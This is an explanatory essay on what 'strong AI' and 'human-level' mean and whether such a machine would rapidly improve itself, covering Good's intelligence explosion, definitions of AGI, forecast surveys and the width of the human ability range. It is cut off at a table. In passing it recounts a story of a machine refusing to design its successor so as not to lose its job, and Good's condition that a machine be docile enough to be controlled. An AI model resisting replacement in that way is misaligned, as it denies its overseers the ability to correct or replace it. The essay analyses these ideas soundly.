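# Strong AI as human-level intelligence, and whether it would rapidly improve itself

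## What "strong AI" means and the claim about self-improvement built on it

Strong AI is a common name for artificial intelligence that matches human intelligence across all kinds of tasks, as opposed to programs that do only one kind. A well-known argument holds that such a machine would soon be followed by smarter ones. People design AI systems, so a machine slightly smarter than people could design a slightly better system than they can. That system could design a better one still, and before long the newest machine would be far smarter than any human. Whether this follows depends largely on what "matches human intelligence" means and on how hard each further improvement would be.

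The British statistician Irving John Good made the classic statement of this claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, a better designer should be able to improve on it. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

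Good's argument starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at everything. It is easy to grant that such a machine would also be better than AI engineers at building AI. Later versions start lower. Chalmers's *The Singularity* starts when machines become more intelligent than humans, and popular versions often start at human level. These versions therefore have to explain how machines get from around human level to far beyond it, a step that Good's definition had made unnecessary.

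In August 1962 B. V. Bowden told British television viewers that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation. His claim is about money, not self-improvement, because people would be paying for the better machine and building it.

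### Two meanings of the term

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that the program explains human cognition. He contrasted this with "weak AI", which he accepted. Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers test hypotheses more precisely.

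Searle's example was Roger Schank's work at Yale on programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

Searle replied with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. With practice, the person gives answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's, but still does not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running one does nothing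 that the person in the room does not do.

Many critics answered that the person is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside the person, who would still know no Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this exchange ever since. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that something else with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. But he denied that running a program is enough for thinking.

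Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but in 2010 he restated its conclusion in terms of consciousness and "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way a mental state is about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the original argument does not directly support the restated conclusion. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language.

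The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same term, "strong AI", for a level of ability. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has a long section titled "Robotics: Strong AI", which opens with the heading "Runaway AI", and the book discusses consciousness separately in later chapters. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), an essay, described strong AI as computer thinking ability that exceeds human thinking ability. That definition requires more than human-level ability, though perhaps not much more at first. Kurzweil expected strong AI around 2029, but did not expect machine intelligence to vastly exceed biological intelligence until the mid-2040s.

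People now often follow Kurzweil in using "strong AI" to mean a level of ability, but they set that level equal to human ability. They use the term in this sense when they say that strong AI would soon improve itself.

### Why the argument depends on ability

In the Chinese room thought experiment, the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and the dispute is over whether there is any understanding behind them. Suppose the people outside instead pass in questions about how to build a better AI system, and the rules yield designs that work when engineers try them. Searle would say that nobody in the room understands the designs. The engineers would still have a better system, and if its rules were better at producing designs, they could put the next round of questions to it.

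Every step of Good's argument concerns the machine's output. Accepting or rejecting the Chinese room argument therefore doesn't commit a reader to a view on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Good mentioned the question of whether a machine could feel pain as an ethical problem, but his argument for the explosion doesn't depend on the answer.

Searle himself saw a closer connection. In a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people by themselves is not a real danger, because such machines literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes the passage. It has limited force as an objection to the explosion, because intelligence in Searle's literal sense differs from the capacity to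 produce good designs. The point about motivation is more serious, since something has to keep the process going, but people can supply the motivation. A company that wants a better system can set its present one to work on the design, and that system need not want anything, just as a chess program can win without wanting to.

Consciousness would matter if an ability needed for self-improvement, such as original research, could exist only in a conscious system. Unconscious machines would then stop improving, but an observer could see from their work that they were failing at the research, without first settling what they experience.

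Some definitions combine the two meanings. IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021), still on the company's website in August 2026, describes a hypothetical AI that has "intelligence and self-awareness equal to those of humans" and faces no limit on the kinds of problem it can solve. A system could easily meet some of these conditions and not others. One that did AI research better than any human team but had no self-awareness would not count as strong AI by this definition, yet it is the kind of machine that could start the process Good described. A self-aware system with the intelligence of an ordinary adult would satisfy the first part of the definition but might be unable to contribute to AI research, as most adults are. No person can solve an unlimited range of problems, so that condition goes beyond human-level intelligence.

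IBM also writes that many people use the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, to evaluate a machine's intelligence. The test looks only at behaviour, so it cannot establish self-awareness, and IBM uses the Chinese room to illustrate its flaws. The confusion matters because someone who works from this definition may reason that strong AI is far off because no machine is self-aware, and then make the unsupported inference that rapid self-improvement must be far off too.

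### Breadth, level and superintelligence

Even when "strong AI" doesn't refer to consciousness, it has several meanings. *Artificial intelligence*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, calls the term "multiply ambiguous" because writers use it for artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence, among other things.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly refers to breadth of ability. An AGI does well in many domains and can apply what it learns in one to another. A chess program that beats every living player has a very high level of ability but no breadth. A system could also have breadth without a high level of ability, if it could make a fair attempt at any task but did none as well as a professional. Many authors nevertheless use AGI as a synonym for human-level AI.

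The EA Forum entry defines human-level AI by comparison with the average or typical human and gives two readings of that standard. On the strict reading, the machine must reach the human level in each of the capacities that make up human intelligence. On the weaker one, its capacities taken together must at least match a human's taken together. A system that translates and programs better than anyone alive but cannot plan a simple journey would fail the strict reading. It may or may not pass the weaker one, because there is no agreed way to weigh programming against planning a journey.

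Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid such difficulties by defining "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do the work of most occupations at least as well as a typical person. Job performance is easier to check than mental capacities, but the definition leaves open whether the AI must match a typical person or a typical member of each profession. For most skilled work, those standards are very different.

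Self-improvement depends on ability at AI research, not on breadth or average ability across all tasks. A machine that surpassed people at AI research alone might start the process even if it were poor at other tasks. The argument usually begins with strong AI because a machine that matches humans at everything will also match them at AI research, provided that "humans" includes AI researchers.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Good called ultraintelligence. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Some compare this transition with the human range, the difference in ability between the least and most able humans at a task. The wider that range is, the further a machine that matches an average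 person may be from doing the work of a leading researcher.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good mostly had in mind a machine that designs other machines, although the phrase "self-improving AI" suggests a program that rewrites its own code, which is also possible. He also responded to a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good wrote that such a machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment.

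Recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next, covers both cases. The loop can run through a whole company that employs thousands of people, buys new chips, and trains each new model from scratch, so no single program has to change itself.

Nor does a program that edits its own code necessarily start a loop. Suppose that a program rewrites its sorting routine and now runs 20% faster. If it is no better than before at finding the next rewrite, the gain is welcome but it does not compound. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving systems, make this distinction exact by separating the thing that changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to apply. In slightly simplified notation, one round looks like this:

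*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, *Φ*ₖ)

*X*ₖ is version *k* of the thing being improved, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback on how it performed, and *I*ₖ is the improver, which uses *X*ₖ and *Φ*ₖ to produce the next version. If *I* stays the same, *X* may get better for a long time, but this is ordinary optimisation. The process becomes recursive when *I* also changes and the new *I* carries out later rounds.

Two experiments in the survey show why the difference matters. A system called AIDE² repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent and keeps the rewrites it accepts, while the outer program that does the rewriting stays fixed. Its developers then compared one of the resulting agents with the original outer program as the improver, starting both from the same point. Three runs of 50 steps on each side ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, a negligible difference. The system had produced better research agents, but the test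 gave no sign that they were also better at improving such agents.

A second system, MetaRSI-v1, did better. With the same starting system and equal budgets for the rounds that followed, an updated improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the old one. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The update therefore made the improver better, at least in this setting, although the budgets exclude the resources used for the update itself. However, gains shrank with each further round for both improvers, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of indefinitely accelerating recursion.

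Even a fully recursive loop can stall if its gains shrink. If the first round adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total will never exceed 20, however many rounds follow. An intelligence explosion is therefore a much stronger claim than recursive self-improvement. It is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by the loop, which requires the gain per month to rise. This can happen because each round brings more than the last, or because the time per round (the generation time) falls faster than the gains do.

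A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Forecasters treat it separately because a new chip factory takes years to build, while a better training method can be used on existing chips as soon as somebody finds it.

### Units of measurement

Arguments about how far and how fast AI would improve use a few measures that are simple but easy to misread.

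An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten. A company that goes from 1,000 chips to 100,000 has increased its number of chips by two orders of magnitude. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, because multiplying by 3.2 twice gives about ten.

**Effective compute** is computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company with 1,000 chips finds a training method that gets the same result with a quarter of the computation, its effective compute equals that of 4,000 chips using the old method. Buying another 1,000 chips would raise that figure to 8,000. Because the measure puts hardware and software on one scale, researchers can use it to describe how much progress a software intelligence explosion would make without any new chips.

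A **standard deviation** measures how widely the scores in a group are spread. On an intelligence test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a person who scores 115 is one standard deviation above the average. If scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, that person scores higher than about 84% of people, and someone two standard deviations above the average, at 130, scores higher than about 98%. These figures show where someone ranks among other people, but not how much more that person can do. A score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100, and the same 15-point difference may matter a great deal in one kind of work and very little in another.

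A **time horizon** measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give the AI the same tasks. If it completes nearly all the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take four hours and hardly any that take a week, its time horizon at 50% reliability is four hours. The AI itself may need only a few minutes for a four-hour task. A 50% success rate is a low standard for most practical purposes. A user who needs the work to be right nine times in ten would have to keep to shorter tasks, so the same system has a shorter horizon at 90% reliability.

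## Which human sets the human level

The claim that an AI has reached human level doesn't specify which humans it matches, on which tasks, or at what cost and speed. Most people don't know Norwegian, for example, so an AI that can translate one Norwegian sentence roughly right already translates the language better than the average adult. It has to handle a newspaper article to match the average Norwegian speaker, and a novel to match a professional translator. Even then, if each chapter takes a month and $100,000 of computing, no publisher will use it in place of the translator.

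The choice of tasks matters too. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and found that most cover only cognitive work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went beyond cognitive work by proposing five tests that include working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Definitions also differ in whether the machine must manage most tasks or every task.

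Human performance also depends on tools. A mathematician with a computer algebra program can solve problems that they could not solve on paper. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, point out that people with unlimited tools could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare superintelligence with people who have only the technology of 2010.

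Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends hold, the computing cost of a given AI task will fall by a factor of at least four each year. A system that costs 64 times a person's wage to do a job would then match that wage within three years. If the threshold for human-level AI also requires AI to cost no more than people, AI may therefore reach it only a few years later than it otherwise would.

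### From the average adult to a whole research field

The lowest threshold in common use is the average adult. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to test for something similar. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, memory and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tests to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of the people the AI outperforms in each faculty. They would measure response speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. This is still a plan without results, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties, including learning and attention, still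 lack good tests.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar somewhat higher. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence testing. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. A perfect score requires more than a university degree, because it represents a person who has mastered everything tested. The framework leaves out physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that psychologists recognise and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude.

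GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing and speech. It got 4 points each for working memory, vision and retrieving what it had learned, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures that November.

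The total also depends on how one averages. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a family of averages that differ in how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. With the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ written as fractions between 0 and 1, the average with exponent *p* is:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When *p* is ½, low scores count for more, and it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 then gets 0%, because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single total can mislead. They write that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

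Morris and colleagues introduced a scheme in 2023 that compares a machine only with adults who have the skill in question. Its written English, for example, would be judged against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of such people on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI at least as well as the 90th, and an "Exceptional" AGI at least as well as the 99th. A system at the next level, superintelligence, outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues don't specify the share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level, but they say it will probably be very high and less than 100%. They place OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at about the Exceptional level.

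The median of all humans is easily confused with the median of *skilled* adults. Genewein and colleagues describe their AGI as the median of today's humans, but equate it with the Competent level, which is the median of skilled adults. The difference is small for reading a bus timetable but enormous for AI research, which the median adult cannot do.

Higher thresholds compare AI with the best people in each field. Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* lists milestones from the forecasting group AI Futures, which defines some of them by gaps between humans. One milestone is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No single person meets this standard, because a top expert in chess or tax law is not also a top expert in nearly every other field.

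Genewein and colleagues go further and compare superintelligence with organisations. Their "ASI" must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field. It must do this across virtually all areas of human activity, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a scale with three steps. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The move from AI to AI+ therefore crosses the upper half of the human range. Defining AI++ requires more than a ranking, because "as far beyond" compares two distances. Standard deviations on an intelligence test cannot serve as the unit, because mice cannot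 take the test. Shanahan (2012) borrowed the term AI+ but said that his use of it relied less on the idea of a scale.

### One model under every definition

Suppose a company has a model much like the best of late 2026. It can prove open theorems, as AI systems did that year with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and it writes software at expert level. But it keeps no lasting memory of what it learns on the job. It is also worse than nearly any adult at organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while a customer tries to swindle it. These weaknesses come from Todd's list of things models did worse than almost all humans in early 2026. Newer models may have overcome some of them, so they are assumptions of the example.

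Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such uneven profiles "jagged". The thresholds give this model very different results:

| Threshold | Humans it is measured against | Tasks, cost and speed | Does the model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | Arguably, if its failures are few enough |
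| Median profile (Burnell and colleagues) | The median of adults with upper secondary education | All ten faculties; speed reported separately | No, if it falls below the median in learning or memory |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Full marks in ten domains, one of which is speed | No; at most 90 points without memory storage |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks, exact share left open | Undecided until someone fixes the share |
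| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures, in Todd) | The best experts in each field | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all areas of activity, about ten times faster | No, except perhaps on a few theorems |
| AI and AI+ (Chalmers) | The average human; the most intelligent human | Overall intelligence | No definite answer without a way to weigh theorems against bathrooms |

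The model is the same in every row. Most of the disagreement comes from the words "most" and "all", because a few bad failures hardly matter under "most" but disqualify the model under "all". Genewein and colleagues would probably not accept even the first row, since they judge current models not yet general enough. But Morris and colleagues observe that individual people also perform unevenly across tasks, and nobody denies them general intelligence for it.

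Some of the results also depend on what counts as part of the system. The company could give the model a notebook to record what it learns and reread every morning. Burnell and colleagues would test the model together with any built-in tools, so the notebook might lift it above the median for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar workarounds, such as feeding a model an entire codebase each time, "capability contortions" that hide a weakness without removing it. They argue that these fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. A test lasting that long could settle the disagreement by showing whether the model with the notebook keeps up with people.

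Whether a model counts as human-level also depends on how much help it gets. It may prove a theorem that a mathematician has stated precisely, but never find a theorem worth proving without help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the well-educated-adult definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters less for self-improvement than it may seem, at least at first, because a company's researchers can supply the prompts.

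### How wording changes the forecasts

Researchers give different dates for human-level AI even when the definitions are almost the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both asked when this would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it.

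The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. This 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, so full automation of labor should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

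They do not know the cause, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. A person who has just pictured the hardest case may well give a later date. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

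A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and others how likely it was within a given number of years. The estimate was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. The headline date of 2047 weights the two equally, so it doesn't show how researchers would have answered either question alone.

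Surveys can also use the same term for different levels of ability. Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" only had to match a typical person in most occupations, a far lower standard than Grace and colleagues set for the same term. Putting dates from the two surveys on one chart therefore compares forecasts of different things.

These forecasts are also three years old, and some have aged badly. In 2023, the respondents expected AI to take 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals, but AI systems were doing this by 2026. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, "computer and mathematical" work was the most common category. This is a reason to distrust the dates, but the gap between the answers to the two questions still shows how much experts' answers can depend on wording, even when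 the questions are nearly equivalent.

### Ranking intelligences on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single line, as these thresholds suggest, with animals low down, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can be excellent at some and hopeless at others. Reducing this to one number requires sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. For any scheme that does so, they argue, another is about equally plausible and gives a very different result.

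Their case is stronger for AI than for people. People who do well on the puzzles in an intelligence test may also tend to do well at other things, so the score has some use as a summary. Current language models score above the human average on such tests, but nobody concludes that they can do everything an average person can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", whose mix of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar in people. They expect AI to exceed people in many areas without ever resembling a human overall.

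This matters for the intelligence explosion because a curve of rising intelligence has to plot a single quantity. If intelligence has no such quantity, "slightly above human level" has no clear meaning, which weakens any argument that starts there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that predictions of an explosion sometimes assume that intelligences can be ranked. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also rejects human performance as the natural reference point, and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks.

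The objection is strongest when a system is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, like the theorem-proving model above. It is weaker when an AI does every cognitive task better than every human, because that AI would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. The objection is therefore weaker against the highest thresholds than against lower ones, if a machine ever reaches them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one will, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from them.

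The argument for self-improvement also doesn't need a line marking human level, because it depends on the machine's skill at AI research rather than its overall intelligence. Researchers can judge that skill by how much more AI systems improve in a year with the machine's help than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for AI that can carry out the entire process of AI research and development without human input, and they list it among the kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. Todd, who thinks AI research could be automated before most other jobs, suggests a practical test. AI has taken over the research when progress would slow down more if a company stopped using AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers.

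One problem with this reply is that AI research is also a mixture of skills, such as writing code, choosing experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true. A system can be as uneven within research as it is across all tasks, and the work may then go only as fast as the part it does worst, unless people do that part. The reply also narrows the conclusion. A loop that runs on research skill alone would produce better and better AI researchers, but showing that they would also get better at everything else requires a further argument. One such argument is that a good enough researcher could find and repair the system's other weaknesses, but this assumes that research can repair them.

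Once the argument rests on research skill, the average human is a poor starting point. An AI that matched the average adult at everything would contribute nothing to the design of its successor. Neither would a slightly better AI, since a person slightly above average cannot do AI research either. An average adult might learn some of it with years of study, and a machine might study much faster, but once the machine could do the research, it would no longer be at the average human level in research skill.

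The popular version of the argument says that a machine slightly smarter than a human would soon improve itself. This therefore works only if "a human" means someone who already does AI research well. The theorem-proving model may be closer to that standard than a machine that matches the average adult in every respect, even though it fails several of the tests for human-level AI.

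## How wide the range of human ability is

The wider the range of human ability, the more it matters which human we use to define human-level AI. If an average adult and a leading AI researcher have nearly the same ability, an AI that matches the average adult will soon match the researcher too. If their abilities are far apart, AI could take years or decades to get from one level to the other. During that time it could do a good deal of useful work but couldn't take over the design of its successors.

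The best-known argument that the range is narrow is a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right. On the scale Yudkowsky prefers, a mouse and a chimpanzee come first, then the village idiot and Einstein right next to each other, and the line continues far to the right. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky thought that place belonged to things like a planet-sized computer. Nick Bostrom later used the picture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

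People use the drawing to support three claims: that minds far more intelligent than Einstein's are possible, that the human range is narrow, and that AI will cross this range quickly. There can be a lot of room above humans even if AI crosses the human range slowly, as happened in chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against other rated players. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any human had reached by 2020 was 2882. The best program was then rated 3558, and programs were still improving. Yet programs had taken about half a century to get from the beginner's level to the champion's.

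A narrow range of human ability doesn't guarantee that AI will cross it quickly, because the time needed is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. Whether the range is narrow also depends on how it is measured. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, and by that measure two humans are closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee. A forecaster instead needs to measure how much work it takes to improve an AI from the bottom of the human range to the top.

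### Similar brains and unequal abilities

One argument tries to infer from the design of human brains how much work it would take to move AI through the human range. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky suggests that they differ only by some minor genetic "engine tweaks". If small changes to a brain account for the difference, then engineers who have built an AI at the village idiot's level should need only small changes to reach Einstein's. AI would then pass through the human range almost before anyone noticed it had arrived.

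Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers described above, rejected this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same. Some can do hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic can repair one of the slow cars in an afternoon. An inventor whose first home-made car reaches two miles per hour has matched the slow rocket cars, but may be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. A broken rocket car, unlike the inventor's car, already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs.

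In the same way, the most intelligent people may have brains of the same design as everyone else's, but with fewer faults. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's. AI reached the level of a dead person long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

Harmful mutations would produce large differences between people even if better brains were extremely hard to design. Each child is born with some new mutations, and natural selection gradually removes the harmful ones, because the people who carry them have slightly fewer descendants on average. Let *U* be the average number of new harmful mutations per child and *s* the fraction by which each one reduces a person's expected number of descendants. If people carry *n* harmful mutations on average, each generation adds *U* and selection removes about *s* × *n*. The number stops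 changing when the two are equal:

*n* = *U* / *s*

Suppose, to use invented figures, that each child has one new harmful mutation and that each mutation reduces a person's number of descendants by 1%. People will then carry about 100 such mutations on average, but by chance some will inherit 80 and others 120. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people with 80 will tend to be noticeably more able than people with 120. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so the resulting differences in ability aren't evidence of how hard that is. Grace allows one exception, where the harm done by a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

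Grace's reply removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it isn't evidence that AI will cross it slowly. Engineers could also be in the mechanic's position. If an AI with an excellent design performs badly because of a bug in its training code, fixing the bug might take it across much of the human range in a day.

There is also direct evidence that people's abilities differ a great deal. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, the research project where Grace works, cites a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Nearly all these people were probably above average, so the full human range should be wider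 still.

Ratios like these can exaggerate differences in ability, though. Suppose writing a scientific paper takes eight steps, all of which have to succeed, and one scientist is a third better than another at each. The better scientist will produce about ten times as many papers, since 1⅓ to the eighth power is roughly ten. AI Impacts also points out that differences in output may come from learning or from skills that have little to do with intelligence.

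### Attempts to reconcile the two views

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing when he first heard it, and later found Grace's evidence about the slow progress of chess programs convincing too. He tried to reconcile them in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He accepted that mutations could explain why people differ, but he was still puzzled that the difference between an average person and Einstein was not trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person.

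One of Alexander's explanations is that human brains did not evolve for chess. He compares a chess player to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong players have found how to use more of the brain's real power. Weak players would then be close to the worst possible play, and the human range in chess would be unusually wide. The range should be narrower for tasks that brains did evolve for, and AI should cross it faster. Alexander thought self-driving cars counted against this. Driving depends on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains do well, yet in 2017 self-driving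 cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another explanation is that AI systems are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but may respond badly to ice or an animal on the road. Its overall performance can stay between that of the worst and best drivers for years, even though few of its separate skills are at a human level. This explanation fits current models well, because their abilities are similarly uneven. Alexander doubted it because he saw no obvious reason why such mixtures should so often average out to within the human range.

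Finally, he suggests that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project took five years to reach the chimpanzee level and kept gaining four points a year, it would need about 38 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

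These scores are invented, and a real measure can support either drawing, depending on how one compares the scores. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. By subtraction, humans are further from chimpanzees (5 points) than chimpanzees are from mice (2 points). By division, chimpanzees are further from mice, because they score five times as high as mice, while humans score only three times as high as chimpanzees.

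If the range of human ability is wide, AI improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross it. Less comfortingly, Alexander also suggests that if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than their ancestors in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent, but engineers could then make it bigger by adding more hydrogen.

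### How long AI took to cross the range

AI Impacts has tried to measure how long AI took to get from weak to very strong human performance. It published summaries for several tasks (AI Impacts, 2020), and the table combines the dates in those summaries with those on its older page about the human range.

| Task | AI at the lower level | AI at the upper level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, about as good as a beginner | 2006, rated above every human | 49 years |
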